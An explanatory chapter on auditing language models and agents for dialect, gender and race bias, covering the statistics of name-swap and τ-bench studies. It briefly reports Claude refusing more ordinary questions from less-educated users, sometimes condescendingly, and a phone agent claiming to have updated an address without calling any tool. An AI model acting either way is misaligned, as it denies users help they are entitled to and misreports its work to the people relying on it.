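Writing style can also change the help people get, even when it isn't a dialect. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, used 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 wrote two versions of each request, one adding and one removing features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), questions tacked onto statements ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely".

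Four models answered the requests. The women-associated wording generally led to replies that were easier to read and used shorter words. On a formality measure that rises with the ratio of nouns to verbs, GPT-4's emails scored 60.2 with this wording and 63.1 with the men-associated wording. Its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7, respectively. For resignation letters, the paper reports two conflicting significance results, and there were only 27 requests. The researchers also describe replies to the women-associated wording as shorter, but the word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

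Plainer writing isn't necessarily worse, and many managers would prefer it. As a partial check, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own letters without knowing which request had produced which. It rated the writers equally competent in 67 pairs, favored the letter from the men-associated request in 25, and favored the other letter in 11. This hints at a disadvantage, but ratings from human readers would be stronger evidence.

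The rewritten requests probably exaggerate the effect. People rated the women-associated versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real requests. One rewrite turned a plain request for a cover letter into a longer message containing both "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?".

The models may also just have matched the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field argue against this, noting that the formality of the request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails. But the gap they want to explain is only about three points, and emails vary in formality for many other reasons, so matching could account for the whole gap and still explain only a few percent of the variation.

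Asking the model to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name made no significant difference to the replies. The models responded to the wording, with little sign that they responded to gender. A man who hedges would also get the plainer email, but women would get it more often if they hedge more.

### Misunderstanding or different treatment

A model may give an AAE speaker worse help because it misreads the question, or because it reads the question correctly but responds differently based on who seems to be asking. Comparing accuracy on AAE and SAE questions can't distinguish these explanations, since either would produce more wrong answers to the AAE questions.

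The cleanest way to isolate different treatment is to keep the question identical and change only the information about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or limited English than when there was no biography. Misreading the questions can't explain the gap, because their wording stayed the same.

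The difference between users is even clearer in the refusals. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user biography. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience of life in a small village. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

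These models are old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user biographies they used were caricatures. Some of the mocking replies were in imitation broken English, so Claude may have treated the biography as a role to play. Still, the gap Haq and Saldías found between Black and White profiles in a newer model is consistent with these results.

The AAE instruction that Haq and Saldías used signalled an AAE speaker without making the main text harder to understand. Quality hardly changed, which suggests that sounding like an AAE speaker had little effect by itself in those two models.

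Testers can also check understanding directly. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) takes excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers and asks models to classify their features and then continue the conversation. The continuation is harder to interpret than the classification because a model can understand AAE and still reply in SAE, as many do.

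If a product searches for information before answering, the search should be tested separately. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) takes health questions from a website where doctors answer patients and checks whether a search system can find the doctor's reply to each question among about 112,000. If the search fails more often for questions in AAE, the model may be given the wrong information for those questions, even if it treats all users the same.

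A tester without access to the search system can ask the chatbot to restate an AAE message in SAE and have an AAE speaker check the restatement. If it is wrong, the model misunderstood the message. If it is right, the tester can submit it in a new conversation. A good answer to the restatement and a bad answer to the original would suggest that the dialect itself affected the quality of the help.

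Lin and colleagues tried a simpler version, telling models to rephrase each problem in SAE and then solve it. Scores on the AAE problems improved but stayed below those on the original SAE problems. The rephrasing may have lost details, or the models may still have been affected by the AAE text, which remained in the prompt. Rephrasing and solving the problems in separate conversations would help show which explanation is right.

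They also argue that misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, citing their test in which typos made SAE as hard to predict as AAE. But text that is hard to predict can still be easy to understand, as with "ruoter". A model may also misread "don't take no breaks" as its opposite even if the wording is familiar. So misunderstanding is still the likelier cause of most of the lost accuracy on these problems, and of Rufus's searches for the wrong jacket.

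## Deciding whether a measured gap is real

Part of any gap between groups may be chance. Changing the name from Todd to Darnell changed three of ten interview decisions, but if resubmitting the same résumés under the same name would also have changed about three, the result is not evidence that the name affected the decisions.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs, usually because the software is designed to pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a model that assigns a 60% probability to "yes" and 40% to "no" will answer "no" about four times in ten. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should never change.

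Even at temperature zero, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation at temperature zero to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

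These rounding differences are tiny, and they change the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. This makes testing harder, because a name is also most likely to change a decision when it is close.

Some systems vary much more than others when given the same request repeatedly. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the main example in this section, repeated identical requests to several models. Llama 3.1 8B, with its temperature set to zero, returned the same score 97.3% of the time. Claude Haiku, whose temperature the researchers could not set, did so only 34.8% of the time.

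### Measuring the noise floor

To find the noise floor, the tester submits each case unchanged several times and counts how often the answers disagree. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues did this with a simulated clinical agent that made six yes-or-no choices about each patient, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. They ran sixteen invented cases ten times each, which gives 45 pairs of runs per case. With Claude Haiku, 8.7% of the paired choices disagreed.

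The floor varied widely between the questions in that average. It was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so the higher figure may partly reflect a vague question. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no obvious relation to the model's size or maker. A tester therefore can't assume that a floor measured on one model or question applies to another.

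Comparing the flip rate with the floor is necessary, but it is a surprisingly weak test. If a model says "yes" with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose it approves one group 40% of the time and another 60% of the time. The floor is 48% for both groups. The chance that one run from each group disagrees is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. In general:

expected flip rate = average of the two groups' floors + (gap in approval probability)²

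A gap of 20 percentage points adds only four points to the flip rate, and a gap of 10 adds one. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence that the model is fair.

The direction of the flips is more informative. If the name has no effect, flips should favour Todd and Darnell equally often. Suppose 30 of 40 flips go against Darnell. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance alone about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test. The original example had three flips, two against Darnell and one for him, which is far too few to show whether the name has an effect.

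A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of 24 choices, but 5 flipped even when the description was unchanged. The 5 may not reflect noise alone, because the researchers had accidentally reworded one step of the baseline prompt.

Testers can reduce the noise in two ways. At temperature zero, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer every time to the same prompt, although a model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut Haiku's noise floor by 39%. But both methods also change the system being tested. If a name raises the probability of approval from 49% to 51%, it changes the answer every time at temperature zero, but adds only two approvals in a hundred at temperature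 1. The audit should therefore use the same settings as the real product.

### How AgentFairBench works

Two of the same researchers worked on AgentFairBench, so the projects are not independent. AgentFairBench contains 48 short invented profiles: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The profiles leave out age, pronouns and anything else that might suggest a group. Each profile appears in a matched set of six versions that differ by name, with one name suggesting each combination of race or ethnicity (White, Black or Hispanic) and gender (man or woman). The benchmark has five names for each group.

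For each version, the model makes a yes-or-no decision and gives a score. The score is 0 to 100 for job applicants, an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5 for loans, and an urgency level from 1 to 5 for patients. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B, with two or three repeats of each version.

The prompts also varied in how much they resembled an agent's instructions. The model had to decide directly, reason step by step first, imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it wanted more information before deciding. A fifth prompt was about as long as the step-by-step one but didn't ask for reasoning, to check whether length alone made a difference.

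Despite the benchmark's name, every condition was a single model call, and no tools ran. In the debate condition, one model wrote both sides in one response. Requests for more information went unanswered, and the decision had to come in the same reply. The results apply to prompts that resemble an agent's and can't show what happens over several real steps.

### Why six groups look further apart than two runs

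For each profile, the spread is the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. In their first draft, the researchers compared the average spread with the average difference between two identical runs. The average spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias.

The difference was almost entirely an artefact of comparing the spread of six scores with the spread of two. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by 4.1, a wider gap that comes only from rolling more dice.

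The size of the effect can be worked out exactly. Take any point x on the score scale, and let F(x) be the chance that one score falls below it. The point lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k fall below x or all k fall above it. The chance that it lies between them is therefore 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k, and adding this up along the whole scale gives the average spread:

average spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

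If the noise follows a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six. The table shows the average gaps when the call-to-call noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and there is no bias.

| Number of scores compared | Average spread in points | Ratio to two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 1.50 |
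| 4 | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 10.1 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 2.73 |

The ratio of 2.25 for six groups does not depend on the size of the noise, so it accounts for nearly all of the original 2.4. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of the time regardless of group, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often.

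To correct for this, Morla and colleagues divided the spread of each profile's six real scores by the spread of six scores simulated with no group effect. They based the simulation on the variation between repeated calls, allowing for more variation in some profiles than in others. Before the correction, 32 of 40 ratios were above 1. Afterwards, only 10 were, mostly where Llama's scores barely changed between repeated calls. The simulated spread was then close to zero, so even a small real spread could produce a large ratio.

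The corrected floor may now be a little too high, which could make the spread comparison miss a real gap. With no bias and a perfectly measured floor, the ratios should cluster around 1, but eleven were reliably below 1. One possible reason is that some of Haiku's repeats came from June and others from August, and the August records don't give the exact version of the model. Any change to the model between those months would have counted as noise. This can't be the whole explanation, since one of Llama's ratios was also too low.

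### Wide spreads and consistent orders

A bias can also be too small to widen the spread but still go in the same direction nearly every time. The invented scores below show the difference for three groups. The second case leaves out random noise to keep the pattern visible.

| Profile | Wide spread: A, B, C | Small shift: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 70, 80 | 80, 82, 82 |
| 2 | 80, 60, 70 | 60, 62, 62 |
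| 3 | 70, 80, 60 | 40, 42, 42 |
| Average | 70, 70, 70 | 60, 62, 62 |

In the first case, the scores for each profile differ by 20 points, but each group comes first once and last once, and the groups' averages are equal. In the second case, the scores for each profile differ by only 2 points, but group A is always last.

A randomization test can detect the second pattern. If the names don't affect the scores, a profile's six scores were equally likely to be assigned to the six groups in any order. The tester shuffles the group labels within each matched set, recalculates the group averages, and records the gap between the highest and lowest. Morla and colleagues did this 10,000 times per test. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, that produce a gap at least as large as the real gap.

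The shuffling has to stay within each matched set. Otherwise, a strong applicant's scores could be swapped with a weak applicant's, and the differences between applicants would hide any effect of the names.

The gap between group averages is a suitable measure because shuffling the group labels changes it. Shuffling doesn't change the spread between the highest and lowest scores within a profile. If a profile's scores are 60, 70 and 80, the spread is 20 however the labels are arranged. Every shuffle would match the real result, so a test based on the spread would always give a p-value of 1, even for a severely biased model.

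In the small-shift example, group A has the lowest score in all three profiles. One shuffle in nine gives the same group the lowest score in all three, so even a perfectly consistent pattern is weak evidence with three profiles, though it would be overwhelming evidence with 24.

### Correcting for many tests

AgentFairBench reports 34 tests, one for each combination of model, task and prompt it covers. If none of the models were biased and the tests were independent, there would still be an 83% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

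Morla and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of accepted results. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a cutoff equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The tester then accepts the largest p-value that falls below its cutoff, along with every smaller one. The p-values below are worked back from the corrected ones in the study.

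| Rank | Hiring test | p-value | Cutoff | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonnet, direct | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 2 | Llama, direct | 0.0003 | 0.0029 | Yes |
| 3 | Fable, debate | 0.0010 | 0.0044 | Yes |
| 4 | Sonnet, debate | 0.0049 | 0.0059 | Yes |
| 5 | Haiku, more information | 0.0124 | 0.0074 | No |

Four results survive correction, but that number depends on a choice the researchers made after collecting the data. They had planned to include every test. Because some hiring tests covered the same profiles twice, they kept only one version of each. That seems sensible, but the original plan would have left six results, and a stricter correction would have left three.

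### What AgentFairBench found

In all four surviving tests, White men's names had the lowest average score, between 1.44 and 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. No lending or triage test survived, and neither did any test of Haiku.

None of the four tests had an unusually wide spread. Two other tests, both of Llama, had spreads reliably above the corrected floor, at 1.89 and 2.40 times the expected size, but the groups did not fall in a consistent order. Llama's noise floor was also unstable in those two tests, so they are weak evidence.

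The direction agrees with Gaebler and colleagues' finding that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. However, the largest gap in the study was against Black men. When Haiku reasoned step by step about job applicants, Black men's names scored lowest, 4.54 points below the top group. This gap narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it resembles the penalty for Black men that An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

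Morla and colleagues consider the direction of the gap their most robust finding, because White men's names came last in both the original twelve hiring profiles and the twelve they added later. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.028, which is one in six times one in six. But that calculation assumes they predicted White men would come last before seeing any results. If they got the idea from the first twelve profiles, only the second twelve test it, and the probability is one in six, which is not very surprising.

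The names are another weak point, since five per group are too few to separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names. Ten volunteers rated the names, and 56% of their ratings of the Black-coded names described them as lower in social status, compared with none for the White-coded names. The volunteers also found White men's names slightly harder to pronounce than the average for the other groups, with "Geoffrey Schroeder" the hardest. White men still came last in three of the four surviving tests after everyone called Schroeder was removed, so pronunciation probably isn't the main reason they ranked last.

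The spread did not rise steadily as the prompts became more like an agent's. For Haiku's hiring scores, the corrected ratio was 0.98 for a direct decision, 1.02 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.99 with the imagined debate and 0.88 with the offer of more information. The longer control prompt gave 0.96, so length made little difference either. The rate of Haiku's requests for more information did not differ significantly between groups.

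### How small a gap a test can detect

Most of the 34 tests detected no gap, which is reassuring only if they could have detected one. A test's *power* is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. To estimate power, Morla and colleagues simulated a model that marked down one group and counted how often the randomization test detected the gap.

| Design | Power for a shift of 0.8 standard deviations | Power for a shift of 0.5 |
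|---|---|---|
| 24 profiles, 2 calls each (hiring) | 98% | 66% |
| 12 profiles, 3 calls each (most lending and triage tests of Haiku) | 92% | 48% |

These standard deviations measure call-to-call noise. If the noise is 4 points, the hiring design would almost certainly detect a 3.2-point penalty but would miss a 2-point penalty about a third of the time. The lending and triage results are decent evidence against a large bias but provide little evidence either way about a moderate one. Low power also affects the positive results, because a small effect is more likely to reach significance when chance exaggerates it. A replication would quite possibly find smaller gaps than these four.

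The researchers recommend 36 profiles with three calls each to detect a shift of 0.5 reliably. Extra calls reduce random noise, but they can't make up for unrealistic profiles or too few names. They also don't help much when nearly every answer is the same. Haiku approved 94% of the loan applications that were meant to be borderline, which left little room for a name to change the outcome.

Tests of yes-or-no decisions need even more cases, because most pairs don't flip. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that if 8.7% of pairs flip when there is no bias, a tester would need about 289 cases to expect just 25 flips.

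### The four-fifths rule

An employer can't judge from statistical significance alone whether a gap is large enough to matter. As a rough guide, American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In the Todd and Darnell example, the rates were 50% and 40%, so Darnell's rate is exactly 80% of Todd's and the tool passes. If Darnell had received one fewer interview, the ratio would have been 60%.

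One of AgentFairBench's 34 combinations fell below the line. When Sonnet made direct hiring decisions, it advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. This was also one of the four tests that remained significant after the correction. But each percentage is based on only 48 decisions, so the counts were 24 and 31. If Sonnet had advanced one more applicant with a White man's name, the ratio would have been 0.806, above the line.

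The four-fifths rule doesn't account for chance, so small samples can trigger it easily. It also uses the ratio between rates rather than the difference, so rates of 2% and 1% fail while rates of 90% and 75% pass, even though the second gap affects far more people. It is best to report the ratio with the number of decisions and a significance test.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including this rule. Employers can still be liable under federal law for hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a group. National Law Review reports that the agency's earlier agenda projected an effective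 date of January 2027 and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The underlying ratio will remain in use in New York City, where a local law requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publication of the ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity.

### When a language model does the scoring

AgentFairBench's main results come directly from the models' decisions and scores. Conversations and letters, however, have to be judged for quality, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. An LLM judge is cheap and can process thousands of replies, but it may share the bias it is supposed to measure.

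Morla and colleagues checked the names in their study by asking four models what social status each name suggested. One model described 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status and another described none of them that way, while the human figure was 56%. A researcher who relied on only one of those models could have concluded that the names strongly signal class or that they don't signal it at all. Morla and colleagues call this use of models circular because the ratings may reflect the same associations that the benchmark measures.

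A judge could hide a dialect gap or create one. Suppose a chatbot gives an AAE speaker a vague, oversimplified answer about a deposit. A judge that can see the question may rate the simple answer as suitable for that customer and give it full marks. If the chatbot instead gives a complete answer in AAE, a judge asked about "professional tone" may mark it down, creating a gap that the customer wouldn't recognise. Törnberg found that all 19 models rated AAE as less professional than SAE, so switching judges may not solve the problem.

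Testers can check the judge as they would any other model, by giving it the same reply after an AAE question and after an SAE question. The two scores should differ by no more than the judge's noise floor, which is how much its scores vary when it rates the same question and reply again. If the judge fails, testers can show it only the reply, or replace general questions about quality with specific ones, such as whether the reply mentions the 30-day limit. They still need a sample of ratings from people, including AAE speakers, because a consistent judge can be wrong about what helps the user. These checks matter most when the judge's score is the main result, as in one of the multi-agent studies discussed later.

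## Testing whether agents that use tools serve dialect speakers equally

An agent that misreads a request may change an order that the customer wanted left alone, unless the agent or the customer notices the mistake in time, whereas a customer can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. A test of agents therefore has to follow each request through to its result.

### How a misread phrase becomes a wrong action

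*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. In a later version of one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size one with clicky switches and RGB lighting, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no such keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

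In an invented example, an AAE speaker writes, "If y'all ain't got no clicky one with RGB, just switch the thermostat." The customer means that if the shop has no such keyboard, the agent should leave the keyboard alone and switch only the thermostat. A model that cancels the two negatives will interpret the condition as "if you have one". Since the right keyboard is out of stock, the agent may then look for a substitute.

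| Step | Correct handling | What can go wrong | Chance of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Find the account by email, or by name and postcode | A misread name matches no account | The agent asks again |
| Read the request | Exchange only the thermostat if the keyboard is unavailable | The agent reverses the condition | The agent asks what the customer meant |
| Check the stock | Find that the keyboard is unavailable | The agent picks a clicky keyboard with no lighting | The agent offers it as a choice |
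| Ask for confirmation | List the thermostat only | The agent lists both items | The customer notices and says no |
| Call the exchange tool | Send the order, item and payment numbers | The agent includes the keyboard | The tool rejects items that are out of stock, but not items the customer didn't want |
| Change the record | Mark the thermostat for exchange | The record includes both items | The agent can't correct it, because the tool works only once per order |

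The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm with the customer, which is the best chance to correct a mistake. This works only if the customer reads the list carefully and the agent understands any objection.

Agents also make these mistakes when dialect plays no part. Yao and colleagues print a conversation from the original task in which GPT-4o exchanged the customer's keyboard before dealing with the thermostat. The tool rejected the thermostat exchange because the order no longer counted as delivered, and the agent transferred the customer to human staff. The customer wrote fluent SAE, so to demonstrate dialect bias, a test has to show that such failures happen more often to dialect speakers.

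An agent that takes phone calls must identify the caller before it can do anything else, and it can fail at this step by mishearing. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) ran the retail tasks as phone calls and found that agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out. Replacing American voices with a range of accents lowered the success rate from 45% to 44% for Google's agent, from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's and from 48% to 30% for xAI's. The voices were synthetic and each had its own speaking style, so accent was not the only thing that changed. Still, the contrast between Google and xAI suggests that developers can avoid much of this loss.

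### How τ-Bench scores success

τ-Bench gives each conversation a score of 1 or 0. To score 1, the agent must leave the shop's database exactly as the task requires, and its messages must contain any information that the customer needed. In one task, the agent has to record the return of a water bottle and also tell the customer two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. If it leaves out one amount, it scores 0. There is no partial credit.

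Checking the database catches failures that a reader of the conversation would miss. In one of the phone calls, the agent told the caller, "I've updated your shipping address", but had not called any tool. However, an agent that changes the right record without asking for confirmation still scores 1, even though it has broken the shop's policy.

The score does not match customers' opinions very well. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Some of the tasks have known faults, but customers can also be satisfied because the agent sounded confident and they didn't notice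 the wrong item in the record. These problems matter less for comparing two groups on the same tasks than for judging how good an agent is.

Results also vary a lot between attempts at the same task. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts less than 25% of the time. One failed conversation is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of the customer's dialect, and a tester needs hundreds of conversations.

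### A test with real customers

In τ-Bench, a second language model normally plays the customer. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people instead. To choose the tasks, they first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successful runs, from zero to five, for a total of 18.

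Each participant did four tasks, two easier and two harder, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers told participants what the customer wanted and instructed them to write as they normally would. They aimed for 40 people in each combination of age group and dialect, but found only 22 AAE speakers aged 55 or over.

| Age | Success, SAE speakers | Success, AAE speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
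| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

After adjustment for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty, SAE speakers had about 1.8 times the odds of success (p < 0.001), which is strong evidence of a gap between the two groups of participants.

The evidence that the gap widens with age is much weaker, although Seshadri and colleagues describe the widening as significant. They tested for a gap within age groups and found one in both older groups, but they report no test of whether the gaps differ between groups. A rough calculation from the number of conversations puts the oldest group's gap between 6 and 31 points. That gap is 10.5 points larger than the youngest group's, but the standard error of the difference is about 8.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

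The kinds of error are more revealing. One conversation could contain several of them.

| Error | SAE speakers | AAE speakers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong details | 25.2% | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Required action missing | 18.5% | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Unnecessary action | 9.5% | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| Required information missing or wrong | 16.2% | 15.5% | 31.4% |

Most of the difference is in the first row. For example, the agent was right to exchange an item but chose the wrong replacement or payment method. It was no more likely to omit requested information for AAE speakers than for SAE speakers. If GPT-4o had made less effort for AAE speakers, I would expect its messages to have been less complete too, so it seems more likely that it lost or confused details.

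The conversations also show no sign of extra attempts to clear up misunderstandings. They averaged 15.0 turns for SAE speakers and 14.9 for AAE speakers, and the agent asked a question in about 56% of its turns with each group. Many of the additional errors apparently went into the record unnoticed.

The study also included people aged 18 to 34 in three other countries. The success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, all between the rates for young SAE and AAE speakers in the United States. These differences were not significant, but with about 160 conversations per country, a gap would have to be around 11 points to reach significance, so a moderate disadvantage for Kenyan or Nigerian customers remains quite possible.

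### Why simulated customers hide the gap

The simulated customers succeeded on these 18 tasks exactly 50% of the time, because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is almost the same as the rate for SAE speakers (50.6%) and nearly eleven points above the rate for AAE speakers. A developer who tests only with a standard simulated customer gets one success rate and cannot see that some customers fare worse.

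Seshadri and colleagues took the absolute difference between the human and simulated success rates at each of the six difficulty levels and averaged these differences, giving more weight to levels with more conversations. The average was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAE speakers.

Both figures are probably too high. If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time in the long run, it has a 33% chance of failing all five trial runs, which puts the task in the "0%" level. Real customers will then seem to do better than predicted, even if they behave just like the simulated ones. The reverse happens at the "100%" level. This affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why the error is larger for AAE speakers.

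Simulated customers also don't write like people. Zhou and colleagues found that people used three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, and the participant took eight.

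This tends to make the agent's job easier. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, people succeeded 63.6% of the time, while the most successful simulated customers succeeded 77.8% of the time. Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, which raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. That increase is nearly as large as the dialect gap. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) accordingly treats the simulated user as part of the measuring instrument.

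One possible remedy is to tell the model to play a particular kind of customer. Seshadri and colleagues added a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The simulated Indian customers then succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 46.2% for real ones. The added details improved the match between simulated and real Indian customers across difficulty levels, but worsened it for Kenyan customers. Zhou and colleagues instead told the model to adopt human habits, such as revealing information gradually and showing frustration. The simulated customer became less polite, as intended, but also far too hesitant, and it resembled people less overall.

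One reason may be that such instructions usually consist of adjectives or demographic labels, so the model has to guess what behaviour they imply, as *Back in Style* (2026) points out. A model told to play an AAE speaker would probably get the grammar wrong, as the models did in Dunlap and McCoy's generated interviews. A developer might then adjust the agent to handle grammar that real AAE speakers don't use. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) adds that when simulated users leave out how some groups behave, the agent's failures harm those groups.

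### Whether dialect caused the gap

All the SAE speakers in the study were White and all the AAE speakers were Black, so the effects of dialect can't be separated from those of race. The researchers also excluded anyone who reported using a mixture of the two varieties.

However, GPT-4o was not told anyone's race. The researchers had replaced the customers' names with codes such as "b63", so the agent had only their messages, unlike in a résumé audit, where the input includes a name. Any effect of race had to come through what people typed, but that could include spelling, the order in which they gave details, or how closely they followed the instructions, as well as AAE grammar.

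The messages may not have contained much AAE. Participants chose the description that best fitted their everyday English, but people who speak AAE at home may well write to a shop in SAE. The researchers report no count of AAE features in the conversations. The messages were also short, at about twelve words each, and many must have been little more than an order number or a "yes". At the rate Dunlap and McCoy found in interviews, habitual "be" would appear only about nine times in the roughly 3,000 messages that AAE speakers sent. Features such as a missing "is" are probably more common, but someone would need to count them to confirm this.

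A more serious problem is that the agent may not have caused many of the failures. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62.2% to the customer, 24.5% to the agent and 11.1% to both. In failed conversations with simulated customers, the shares were 40.0% for the customer and 48.9% for the agent. The researchers don't give separate figures for the two dialects. If the shares were the same for both dialects, failures caused by the agent alone would account for less than three of the eleven points.

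Some of these customer errors come from the role play. One task describes a customer with $1,131 of credit left and an order worth more than $1,160, followed by four fallback plans to try in order. A participant can easily lose track of these plans, but a real customer already knows what they want. Other errors are harder to classify. If the agent proposes the wrong lamp and the customer says yes without checking, both have made a mistake, and the agent's wording may have caused the customer's.

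The agent is also old, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and current models are far more capable. Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent, and 12% of their participants were Black, but they report no results by race or dialect. The GPT-4o study is therefore good evidence that Black AAE speakers got worse results than White SAE speakers from one 2024 agent, but much weaker evidence that the agent misunderstood their dialect.

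### Changing only the wording

*Lost in the Request* (October 2026), a study of email assistants, avoids most of these problems by not using human customers. Chen, Dutt and colleagues rewrote existing requests in different styles and varieties of English and checked whether the assistant still produced the same result. They used three recent models: gpt-5.6-terra, gpt-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6.

The researchers used three benchmarks. *EnronQA* has 400 questions about people's emails. A search system finds five emails and the model answers from them, so this is not really a test of an agent. *ToolTalk* has 50 conversations in which the model calls tools over several turns, and a conversation succeeds only if the model makes every required call and no wrong ones. *WorkBench* has 90 email tasks, and success depends on the final state of the records, much as in τ-Bench. ToolTalk and WorkBench test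 real tool calls, unlike AgentFairBench, in which no tools ran.

A rule-based program called Multi-VALUE converted the requests into Indian, Singapore, Nigerian and Black South African English, but not AAE. The program draws on an atlas in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 varieties of English, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. Chen and colleagues kept details such as usernames, addresses and times unchanged. A language model rewrote the requests in the other styles, including a formal style and an indirect style, in which the user hints at what they want.

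The table shows how each version changed the score of gpt-5.6-terra, in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the researchers give them.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 (−25.3 to −4.7) | −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.3) |
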